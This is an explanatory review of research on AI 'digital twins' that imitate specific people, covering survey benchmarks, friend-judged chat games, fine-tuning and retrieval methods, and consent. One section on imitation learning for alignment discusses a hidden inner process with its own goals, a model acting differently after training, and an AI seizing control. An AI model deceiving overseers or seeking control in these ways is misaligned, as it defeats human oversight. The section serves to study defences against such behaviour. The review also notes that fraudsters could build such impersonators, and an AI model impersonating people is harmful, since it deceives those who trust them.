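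A broad model can also write in almost any manner that someone describes or demonstrates, but it needs samples of a particular person's writing to match theirs. It must also use that person's habits about as often as they do, and at the same points in a conversation. When Wellyanto and colleagues had friends impersonate one another in a text chat, most groups recognised each other by vocabulary, by small habits such as spellings and emoji, and by how conscientious and outgoing the writer seemed. The researchers' AI system, which imitated the lead author, reproduced many of his or her habits but overdid them. One friend noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, whereas the lead author often uses it at the end.

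An agent can learn about a shared past only from data, and much of that past was never written down. The agent also has to notice when a memory is relevant. In one game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the friend questioning him had gone for a bachelor party. The AI system was in the same chat but didn't follow up on the mention. It rarely used biographical details, even when the message archive contained them. A better base model could help the agent notice when a memory is relevant, but it can't supply memories that are missing from the data.

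Consistency within a conversation depends mostly on the base model and the software around it. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that personas drift over long dialogues unless developers train models against it. Consistency over years is a different problem, because people change. Guo and colleagues found that adding older messages made simulated replies more similar to the volunteer's real ones up to about eight years back, after which similarity stopped improving and fell slightly. They measured only overlapping words, but they plausibly suggest that old messages describe someone the volunteer no longer quite is. An agent meant to stand in for someone over the coming year would also have to learn as that person learns, but archives are much better evidence of what people came to believe than of how they came to believe it.

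### Reproducing ignorance and mistakes

A broader base model helps an agent do whatever the person can do, but makes it harder for the agent to fail where the person would. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to take Norwegian reading tests as a typical child of 10 or 11, and told them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 got 69% of the questions right, while the models got between 96% and 99%. The spread of the pupils' scores was closer to that of random guessing than to any model's.

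Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by having the model extract a few statements from the text and then answer from those alone, much as a child with limited working memory might. This method reproduces the scores of a whole population of pupils better, but nothing in it makes the simulated child miss the same questions as a particular real child.

Instructions can lower a model's score too. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) reports that most models did worse at mathematics when told to play a weak student, though the size of the drop varied widely between models. Giving them one worked example tended to make the drop smaller, whether or not the example was correct.

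Matching the person's overall score is not enough, and can make an imitation worse. Suppose a pupil gets 70% of the questions right and always fails on percentages. If a model makes random errors at the same rate, both are right on 49% of the questions ($0.7 \times 0.7$) and both are wrong on 9% ($0.3 \times 0.3$), so they agree on 58%. A model that never makes a mistake agrees with the pupil on 70%. To do better than the perfect model, the agent has to predict which questions this pupil will get wrong, and that takes data about the pupil.

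The same problem affects the method that *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes for simulating realistic ignorance, which it calls "nescience". A supervising model estimates the probability that someone with a given background would know a fact, and lets the simulated person use the fact with that probability. If 30% of history teachers know a certain chemical formula, about three in ten simulated teachers will know it. But Nora either knows the formula or doesn't, and an imitation of her that draws afresh each time could know it on Monday and not on Tuesday. It would need to draw once and remember the result or, preferably, find out whether she knows it.

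Whether people want an agent to reproduce a person's mistakes depends on the use. Teachers who want to practise correcting misconceptions need a simulated pupil who has them. Someone delegating a budget probably doesn't want the agent to repeat their arithmetic errors, and would be better off with an agent that serves them rather than one that imitates them.

### Nora's week

Suppose that in a week Nora does 100 tasks that an agent could in principle do on a computer. The third column counts the tasks the agent can do at least as well as she does. The last column counts those it would also do the way she would, with the same choices, manner and mistakes.

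| Task type | Tasks | Done at her level | Also done as she would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work emails | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Marking essays | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Bills and bookings | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Messages to friends and family | 30 | 27 | 6 |
| Settling pupils' disputes | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 45 |

The agent does 90% of her tasks at her level, and half of those as she would, so it imitates her on $0.9 \times 0.5 = 45\%$ of the week. (One of the bookings and bills is the water bill, which the agent paid.) In symbols, if $w_i$ is the share of the week that task type $i$ takes up, $c_i$ the share of those tasks done at her level, and $f_i$ the share of those also done as she would, then

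$$F = \sum_i w_i c_i f_i = C \times \bar{f}, \qquad C = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \bar{f} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i c_i}$$

Neither $C$ nor $\bar{f}$ can exceed 1, so their product $F$ can't exceed the smaller of them. With $\bar{f}$ at 50%, a base model that does all 100 tasks at her level would raise the total only from 45 to 50. Raising $\bar{f}$ to 80% with the old base model would bring the total to 72. Improving the base model was the right priority when models could do only a tenth of such a week, but it can add much less once $C$ is near 1. The calculation assumes that a better base model leaves $\bar{f}$ unchanged, which experiments would need to test.

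The difference looks even larger when measured by breadth. With equal weights and a pass mark of 70%, the agent passes all five task types on competence, so its breadth is 1. If it must also do the tasks as Nora would, it passes only one type, bills and bookings, and its breadth falls to 0.2.

The 45% is an upper limit on how well the agent imitates the whole week, because each task is judged separately and checks across tasks can only lower the figure. The agent might write to Nora's sister on Monday and to her mother on Thursday, each time as Nora plausibly would, but give them different reasons for missing the same dinner.

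### Ways of building a twin

The simplest way to give a model data about someone is to put it in the prompt. Researchers have used transcripts of two-hour interviews and answers to 500-question surveys. This works with any base model, including those available only as an online service, and switching to a newer model takes little more than pasting in the same text. But the person has to spend time answering the questions, and people may describe themselves differently from how they act. The model may also use the description badly. When Ye and colleagues told each twin how highly its owner had rated earlier conversation partners, the twin relied on that figure instead of weighing it against the new conversation.

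Retrieval searches an archive of existing records for passages related to the current conversation and adds them to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that drew on 434,085 messages from about ten years and fetched the 50 most similar passages for each reply. Those passages made up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens, and the rest included a personality profile, notes on style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Retrieval supplies facts and past opinions, and adding new messages keeps it up to date. But it misses relevant memories that are worded differently, and it raises a privacy problem, since the archive contained messages from or to 2,949 other people who hadn't agreed to this use.

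Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's own writing. Developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval on one volunteer's messages, using a small, 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short answer in the volunteer's style ("mysteries and sci-fi"), while the model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Friends ranked the two methods combined above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and above fine-tuning alone in 61%. *IMPersona* (2025) also combines fine-tuning with retrieval from the person's messages. But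 developers need access to the model's parameters to fine-tune it, and they have to repeat the training for every new base model.

Fine-tuning can also damage the model. Ye and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on the speech of many people, with at most about 1,200 words of conversation from each. The resulting twins repeated whole sentences in 74% of their simulated calls, compared with 6% without the adapter. Guo and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages from one person's archive, which may be why their fine-tuning helped.

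The remaining method, activation steering, changes the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. Developers look for a direction in these numbers that is associated with a trait or a person, called a steering vector, and add some of it at each step. This takes no space in the prompt, and in principle the strength can be adjusted. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, adding a person's own steering vector did not help the model predict that person's speech, and steering towards a personality trait slightly lowered the model's score for that trait. These results come from one model with 27 billion parameters, but at present there is much better evidence for putting data in the prompt, and adding fine-tuning where there is enough writing to learn from.

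### Imitating a trusted person

Wellyanto and colleagues mention some fairly ordinary uses for such agents: drafting emails, attending routine meetings, answering surveys and preserving the conversation of someone who has died. They point out that their system needed no special hardware or training, so a fraudster with a text archive could build something similar.

A more ambitious use comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If an AI system does only what a trusted person would do, it should be about as safe as that person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with mathematical guarantees of this kind. It works as follows:

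1. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person, called the demonstrator, and gives each a prior weight.
2. Each time the demonstrator acts, it raises the weights of the models that predicted the action and lowers the others.
3. It keeps a set of leading models. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of all models that are at least as likely.
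4. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
5. It acts with those probabilities, and with whatever probability is left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one leading model gives Nora a 90% chance of accepting an invitation and another gives 60%. The imitator accepts 60% of the time, declines 10%, and asks her the other 30%. If the second model gave only 10%, the imitator would ask 80% of the time. When all the leading models give the same probability, it doesn't need to ask.

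Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that anything very unlikely to happen under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true model, that model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. When $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, this is 99.9%. The guarantee on asking is much weaker. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking, and with these values and two possible actions the limit is about $5 \times 10^{34}$. The imitator can do far better than that. In a toy example about recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, it asked for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

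The guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The true model of the demonstrator has to be on the list from the start, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. For a real person, that model would have to include their private memories, the gaps in their knowledge and how they would learn from future events. The person also has to be available to answer. The guarantee about unlikely events also requires the world to respond the same way whether the person or the imitator acts. This fails if Nora's friends realise they are talking to a machine and behave differently.

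*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, presented the design as a defence against a trained model that contains a hidden process with goals of its own. If such a process corrupted one leading model's predictions, they would differ from the other leading models' predictions, and the imitator would ask for help. This works only while an uncorrupted model remains in the leading set.

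In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a less formal argument about advanced imitators in general. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. One of the six objections they address is that an imitator of human planning must contain a planner, which might discover that seizing control serves its ends. They reply that the imitator only has to imitate ordinary human planning, and that a planner inside the program produces a plan without anything to carry it out. Another objection is that a hidden process might imitate well during training in order to act differently later. They reply that a process that only approves a working imitation adds nothing to the imitation's accuracy, so training should tend to remove it, though they admit this argument isn't conclusive.

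The argument applies only to systems that are trained purely to imitate and do it very well. Developers also train today's frontier models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not a person would have reached them that way, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to a twin built on such a model. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Pure imitation is also limited, because an imitator that acts only as its demonstrator would can work faster and in many copies but can't be expected to have much better judgement.

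## Testing an imitation of a specific person

The safety argument for imitation applies only to very accurate imitators, and the 45% figure for Nora's week was invented. To find out how accurate real imitators are, researchers have mostly asked an imitator and the person it imitates the same survey questions, or had people who know the person chat with both.

### The survey test

A careful survey test works like this:

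1. Researchers collect data about a person, such as an interview or a long questionnaire, and build the twin from it.
2. The person answers a further set of questions, which the researchers keep out of the twin's data. They also drop any question that nearly repeats something in that data.
3. About two weeks later, the person answers the same questions again.
4. The twin answers them.
5. The base model answers them with no personal data, and then with only a few facts such as age, sex and education.
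6. The researchers compare each set of answers with the person's first set.

Step 3 is there because people are inconsistent, and it would be unfair to expect a twin to match someone better than they match themselves. Let $A_{\text{twin}}$ be the share of questions on which the twin gives the person's first answer, $A_{\text{retest}}$ the share on which the person gives that answer again, and $A_0$ the share on which the base model gives it without personal data. Then

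$$R = \frac{A_{\text{twin}}}{A_{\text{retest}}} \qquad\quad G = A_{\text{twin}} - A_0 \qquad\quad g = \frac{A_{\text{twin}} - A_0}{A_{\text{retest}} - A_0}$$

$R$ is agreement relative to retest, $G$ is the gain from personal data, and $g$ is that gain as a share of the gap between the base model and the retest. Suppose Nora repeats 80% of her answers, her twin matches 70% of them, and the base model alone matches 60%. Then $R$ is 87.5%, $G$ is 10 points and $g$ is 50%. The base model has no data about Nora and still gets an $R$ of 75%, so the twin's 87.5% doesn't show that it is a near copy of her.

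The retest isn't a strict ceiling on a twin's score either. If Nora gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, her answers on two occasions agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). A twin that always gave her usual answer would match her first answer 90% of the time, for an $R$ of about 110% ($0.9 / 0.82$). A twin with an $R$ of 100% may therefore still have room to improve.

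### Matching a population and missing the person

It is easier to check whether a set of twins gets the totals right, because nobody has to match each twin to its person. But correct totals don't show whether each twin answers as its own person would. Suppose 60 of 100 teachers support a longer school day. If someone shuffled the teachers' answers and gave one to each of the 100 twins, 60 of the twins would support it too, but each twin would have only a 52% chance of agreeing with its own teacher ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$).

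A model that predicted yes for every teacher would be right about 60 of them. It would be more accurate about individuals than the shuffled twins, but a pollster would prefer the twins because the model would show unanimous support. Neither would help Nora, since neither contains any information about what distinguishes her from her colleagues.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

The best-known survey test is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on matters such as race and policing. Sociologists had written the interview script for another project, so it was not tailored to the test. The participants then took a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.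 They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

People quote two results from this study, 85% and 72.8%, which are calculated differently. The 85% comes from the first version, where twins built from the interviews matched 68.85% of the participants' GSS answers, divided by the 81.25% of their own answers that the participants matched on a retest. The 72.8%, which Ye and colleagues cite, comes from the current version and is the agreement before that division. The participants' own figure there is 79.5%, so the result comparable to the 85% is about 92%, an improvement on the first version.

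The two versions also differed in their twins and questions. The twins behind the 72.8% had the person's survey answers as well as the interview, and they ran on Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o. The researchers had also removed 27 questions that were too similar to something in the interview, which left 150. The last column of the table below uses the most common answer to each question as the starting point $A_0$.

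| Source of the answers | Agreement | Relative to retest | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75% as high as people's own consistency on retest, so the relative figures make all the twins look closer to their people than they are. Interviews still closed half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, whereas demographic facts closed almost none.

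The 72.8% probably overstates how well these twins would handle an unfamiliar topic. When a twin with survey data answered a GSS question, the researchers hid the person's answers to that question and up to three others in the same prompt, but not the rest of the survey. The GSS has seven questions about when abortion should be legal, so a twin predicting the answer to one could see the answers to some of the others. That task is closer to filling gaps in a questionnaire than to predicting a new opinion. In the first version, Park and colleagues also hid every answer in the same category from 100 twins built on survey and game results, and those twins reached only 76% of retest. Interviews contain fewer of the answers, but they still include the answer to about one GSS question in ten.

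The average also mixes facts with opinions. In the GPT-4o run, the interview twins got people's marital status right 97% of the time, which takes little more than reading the transcript. They correctly predicted people's answers on whether most people can be trusted 47% of the time.

Personal data made no measurable difference to how well the twins predicted choices in the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much of a sum of money to give away. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gives a typical error of 0.28. The twins' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, and the participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. An interview may record how generous someone believes they are without showing what they do when generosity costs them money.

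Some numbers in the first version were wrong. One programming error scored many answers against another question's options when calculating correlations, and fixing it lowered the GSS correlation from 0.74 to 0.61. Another inflated an effect size, and fixing it lowered the correlation between simulated and real effects across the five experiments from 0.98 to 0.68. Park and colleagues regard the corrections as immaterial. That is fair for the 85%, which neither error affected, but the striking correlation of 0.98 is now 0.68, which is weak evidence from five experiments. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

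### High agreement with low correlation

Agreement counts how often a twin gives its person's answer. Correlation across people measures something else, which is whether the people who differ from the rest have twins that differ in the same direction. On lopsided questions the two can come apart completely. Here are two invented sets of twins for 100 people, six of whom answer yes to some question:

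| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Person yes, twin yes | 0 | 4 |
| Person yes, twin no | 6 | 2 |
| Person no, twin yes | 2 | 2 |
| Person no, twin no | 92 | 92 |
| Agreement | 92% | 96% |
| Correlation | −0.04 | 0.65 |

Set A matches its people's answers 92% of the time but doesn't give a yes for any of the six who said yes. Set B gives a yes for four of them. Agreement rises by only four points, because the other 94 people make up most of the total, but the correlation rises from about zero to fairly strong.

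A real example is the GSS question of whether a police officer may hit a citizen who has used vulgar or obscene language. The twins had learned the answer that nearly everybody gives. In the GPT-4o results of Park and colleagues, they agreed with their people 94% of the time, as often as the people agreed with themselves, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was −0.01.

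A high correlation can also be misleading, because researchers can calculate it in two ways. They can compare all the people with their twins on one question, or compare one person's answers to all the questions with the twin's. The per-person figure is usually much higher, because some questions get higher answers from almost everyone. A twin that gave only the average answer to each question would score well on it. In the first version of their study, Park and colleagues reported a per-person correlation of 0.66 on the economic games, so the twins predicted fairly well which games people are generous in. But for the same kind of twin, the average correlation across people within each game was 0.09, so the twins barely predicted which people are generous.

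### Nineteen studies with one group of people

The largest test of individual differences used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions, including ones about their personality, politics, reasoning and attitude to money, in four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. The first test of "twins", models that imitate a person using that person's answers, found 72% agreement between the twins' answers and the people's. This was 88% of the agreement between people's own answers when they were asked the same questions twice. The test did not compare these twins with ones given only demographic facts.

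Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, luxury goods and privacy, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. Many of the questions were new, so their answers could not have been in the twin's data or the base model's training data. The accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. It divides the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 gets 0.83.

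| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Of the 0.119 improvement over random answers, the model achieved 0.105 without knowing anything about the person. The full data added 0.014, and its 0.002 advantage over the 14 demographic facts could easily be chance. (A model with no personal data has a correlation above zero because some people saw different versions of a question.)

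The correlation did improve with the full data, which can happen without a gain in accuracy. In an example from the paper, one person answers 2 on a question about feeling a lack of control, and another with similar demographics answers 4. Twins given only demographic facts both answer 3, while twins given the full data answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still off by one, but the full-data twins correctly show which person feels less in control. Peng and colleagues conclude that today's twins are somewhat useful for sorting people but barely better than the base model at reproducing people's actual answers.

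People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how closely a twin's answers can correlate with theirs. Under the usual assumptions about measurement error, a twin that perfectly predicted everyone's stable opinions would correlate with their answers on a single day at the square root of the retest correlation. With a retest correlation of 0.64, for example, the limit is 0.8. Inconsistency alone could explain a correlation as low as 0.20 only if the retest correlation were about 0.04, which is implausible for ordinary survey questions.

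The limits of the data explain more of the twins' weak predictions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on the same 500 answers, separately for each outcome, and gave it the responses of up to 650 other participants. Its correlation never reached 0.29. The twins, which were given none of those responses, did about as well as the program did with 180 participants' responses. So the base model makes decent use of the personal data when ranking people, but the data doesn't help much in predicting how someone will react to, say, a particular news article.

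Peng and colleagues name five distortions in the twins' answers:

- Insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin with full data was also closer to the base model without any data (an average distance of 0.175) than to its own person (0.252).
- Stereotyping. The same twins were closer still to twins that had only demographic facts (0.132).
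- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- Ideological bias. Twins thought better of other people than their owners did and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They also reported less use of TikTok and Netflix.
- Hyper-rationality. Twins tended to know every factual answer and to avoid common errors of judgement. They did not fall for a new test of whether people stick with the default option, but they showed a strong default effect on a famous published version, presumably because the base model had read about it.

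Park and colleagues have since run several of the same checks on their own twins and found a different result for individuation. Their twins with only demographic facts agreed with the uninformed base model 75% of the time and with their person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues would predict. With interviews and surveys, the twins agreed with the base model 64% of the time and with their person 73% of the time. The accuracy gap between education groups also shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7, but hyper-rationality did not decrease.

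The newer base model may account for part of the difference, but the questions probably matter at least as much. Park and colleagues asked about religion, work and politics, which a life story covers well and a survey covers directly, while Peng and colleagues asked people to react to things they had never seen. An agent standing in for someone for a week would face both kinds of question. The results on familiar topics show what a twin can do with relevant data, but the 19 studies are a better guide to how it performs without that data.

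A separate analysis of Twin-2K-500 supports the more pessimistic reading. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested twins built on six base models on 17 tasks and found accuracies of 68% to 72%, similar to the original 72%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random matching would produce. Per-person correlations were much higher, as in the economic games.

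The twins often failed to make the mistakes that people make. In an anchoring task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually pulls their estimates towards it. Twins on one model gave the correct figure of 54 in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, which roughly 45% of people typically refuse, refusal rates for twins on five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. This is the ignorance problem from the previous section on a larger scale. Giving the models hundreds of each person's answers, including results from cognitive tests, did not fix it.

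Zhang and Ma also found, using surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic, that giving the twins a different date or a description of different recent events made little difference to how well they predicted people's answers. On a personality test, giving the twins only the few earlier answers most relevant to each trait worked nearly as well as giving them all the available data. More data about a person helps mainly if it is relevant to the question, which is consistent with the weak results on unfamiliar questions.

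### The Personal Imitation Game

Surveys can't show whether a twin talks like its person. Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test this and reported the results in November 2026. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players under false names, then has to say which one is somebody the judge knows and which is imitating that person. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In the human-only version, anyone who tried to tell the players apart by asking personal questions was disqualified.

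The researchers first ran the game with groups of three friends. They then added an AI system that imitated the lead author, and invited 20 of his friends without telling them that a machine would be playing. In some rounds the judge had to choose between the AI system and a friend who was imitating the author. In others the AI system played against the author.

| Players | Judge's choice | Rounds | 95% interval | p-value |
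|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person and a friend imitating them | Real person | 17 of 30 (57%) | 39–73% | 0.58 |
| AI system and a friend, both imitating the author | AI system | 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% | 0.34 |
| The author and the AI system | The author | 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% | 0.26 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from an even split if the judges were guessing. None of the three p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true rate in the last row were 65%, an experiment would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

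Friends chose the author over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. This result is not significant, but it doesn't show that friends can't tell the two apart. A perfect imitation would win half of its rounds, and this one won 35%, with an interval from 18% to 57%. That range is consistent with a perfect imitation and with one that friends usually detect. Wellyanto and colleagues offer the ordering (author first, AI system second, friend third) as a hypothesis.

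The first row is the most informative because it suggests how hard the game is. People who knew each other well picked out their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, and one of the closest groups got all three rounds wrong. If people can't reliably recognize a friend from ten minutes of typing about an elephant, fooling a judge in this game is weak evidence that a system captures a person. A longer game that allowed personal questions would be harder for an imitator and more like an ordinary friendship.

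Other features of the design could have favoured either side. The human imitators had to improvise, while the AI system had ten years of messages to draw on. The author had to keep two conversations going at once, which may have made him less like himself. All 20 friends were men, and the AI system imitated only one person. Six of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, but only when the researchers asked.

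### Judges who know the person

Two earlier tests used simpler formats. In IMPersona, each judge knows the person being imitated, chats with a single partner and says whether that partner is human. By Wellyanto and colleagues' account, the best system passed 44.4% of the time and needed both fine-tuning and a layered memory to do so. This can't be compared directly with the 35% above, because judges in that test chose between two players, so a perfect imitation should win 50% of the time. In IMPersona, a perfect imitation should pass as often as judges accept the real person as human, which could be 90% or 60% of the time depending on how suspicious they are.

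The Individual Turing Test replaces live conversation with a ranking task. Guo and colleagues gave judges several possible replies to a message, and the judges ranked them by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Friends were much harder to fool than strangers, which is the clearest evidence that a test of individuation needs judges who know the person. A stranger can judge only whether a reply sounds human and fits the conversation. The format gives better control over what each judge sees, but it can't show whether a system that writes one convincing reply would repeat or contradict itself over a long conversation. Like the AI rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the test relies on a single person's archive, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between people.

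### Twins that meet strangers

A twin could also meet people on its owner's behalf and report whether they and the owner would get on. Ye and colleagues tested this with recorded video calls between strangers, who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. They chose 355 calls involving 710 different people and built each person's twin only from that person's other calls. For each chosen call, the two twins then had four simulated first conversations. After each one, a twin rated its partner from 1 to 7.

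The average of the twins' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.277 with the average of the real people's. When the same model read the transcript of the real call, the correlation was 0.321, so the simulated conversations kept most of the information the model could use from the real ones. When the researchers swapped in a conversation between a different pair of twins, the correlation disappeared (−0.038). The prediction must therefore have depended on how these two twins talked to each other, not just on the descriptions of their owners.

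The twins' predictions reached a modest 0.277. A simple statistical formula that used questionnaires and each person's earlier ratings reached 0.330 without simulating any conversation, though the twins contained some information that the formula lacked.

The twins did worse at judging as their own person would. When one person in a pair had liked the other more, the twins identified which one only 53–54% of the time, which is compatible with guessing. Their ratings were also much harsher than people's, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 when the real average was 6.0. So a twin could give its owner a hint about whether two people will enjoy talking, but it can't yet reliably predict how much the owner will like the other person. Ye and colleagues got better results by training a small formula to combine the twin's impressions with its owner's past ratings, so that the twin was only one source of evidence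 for the final judgement.

This design has an advantage over the surveys and the chat games because it checks a prediction against how much two people liked each other after a real conversation, which the researchers kept out of the twins' data. But the outcome is narrow, since most people gave their partner a high rating, which left little variation to predict. There were also only one to three earlier ratings per owner to learn from. The simulated meetings work better in some settings than in others. In a pilot with negotiations, the model scored 0.523 at predicting liking from the real transcripts but only 0.159 from the twins' versions.

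### The consent of other people

A twin built from an interview needs data from one person, who can consent to its use. Park and colleagues worked with an ethics board for more than six months on their consent procedure. They told participants that the data would go into models that imitate them, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that later models might infer more from the same interview. Participants have 25 years to withdraw their data.

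A message archive mostly contains other people's messages. The researcher imitated in the Personal Imitation Game had written only 38.9% of the messages in his, and the rest came from people who had not agreed to take part. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced names with codes, and let no other researcher see the messages. A moderator watched each game in case the system revealed something private, but it never did. These precautions also limit the imitation, because a twin without the names of its owner's friends can't talk about them as the owner would.

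Commercial products now raise the same issue. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. Critics objected mainly that the people who exchange messages with the user get no notice and can't refuse. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that messaging platforms should handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, honour a refusal for a particular conversation and cut off access later. They concede that a platform can't now reach everyone in a ten-year-old archive to ask for permission, and that some of those people have died.

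Protecting these people also makes the experiments harder to repeat. The data agreement for the video calls prohibited outside services, so Ye and colleagues could use only a model they could run themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their processed archive when the study ended, so nobody can replay the game on the same messages with a newer model. Google has also retired the model they used, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

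## Whether a more capable model imitates a person better

The most direct way to find out whether broader models imitate people better is to repeat the same test with base models from several generations, though nobody can replay the Personal Imitation Game with a newer model. The people, personal data and questions must stay the same throughout, and each model should answer every question once with the personal data and once without it.

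The run without personal data matters because a model can improve in two different ways. Here are invented results for Nora's twin:

| Base model | Match without her data | Match with her data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| New model X | 66% | 72% | 6 points |
| New model Y | 61% | 72% | 11 points |

X is better than the old model at guessing what people in general would say, but Nora's data improves its guesses no more than it improved the old model's. Y is hardly better at guessing about people in general, but her data improves its guesses almost twice as much as it did the old model's. Only Y's result would show that capability helps with individuation. If a study publishes only the scores with personal data, readers can't tell whether a new model is like X or like Y.

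### Changing the model behind a twin

Published studies of digital twins partly test whether a more capable model imitates a person better. In the original tests of *Twin-2K-500* (2025), twins given the same data matched 71.7% of people's answers when run on GPT-4.1-mini and 69.4% when run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the data in another format, the full GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini by only 0.6 points.

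Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on their 19 studies, giving each model the full personal data. None was significantly better than GPT-4.1. The comparison was slightly unfair to the newer models, though. GPT-4.1 did best at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. At that setting, the correlation between its answers and people's was 0.232 instead of 0.197. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro ran at a temperature of 1, which may have lowered their correlations. Averaging several answers from each twin would have reduced this problem.

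The run without personal data covered only GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments. Personal data raised the correlation for all three, but the models are too old to show whether later generations gain more from it.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these predictions with a stricter measure. They subtract the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat{z}_{pi}$ is the twin's answer and $\bar{z}_i$ is the human average, the score is

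$$R^2 = \text{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i,\ \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i\right)$$

On this measure, a twin gets no credit for knowing what most people say. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10% with no personal data, 2.19% with 14 demographic facts, and 4.44% with all the data, which included 500 answers. The four other models, given all the data, scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, so the lowest-scoring one only matched GPT-4.1's score with demographic facts alone.

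Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of which base model imitates a person best. Predicting each person's answers from the average of the other participants' answers was 76.9% accurate, while the best twin was 75.8% accurate. A new model could gain a point of accuracy just by estimating averages better.

Zhang and Ma varied both the model and the amount of personal data in a test of personality questions. They used four fairly recent models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 Plus and gpt-oss-120b. The personal data given to the model accounted for most of the differences in performance, and the choice of model for much less. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, did best overall, ahead of the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

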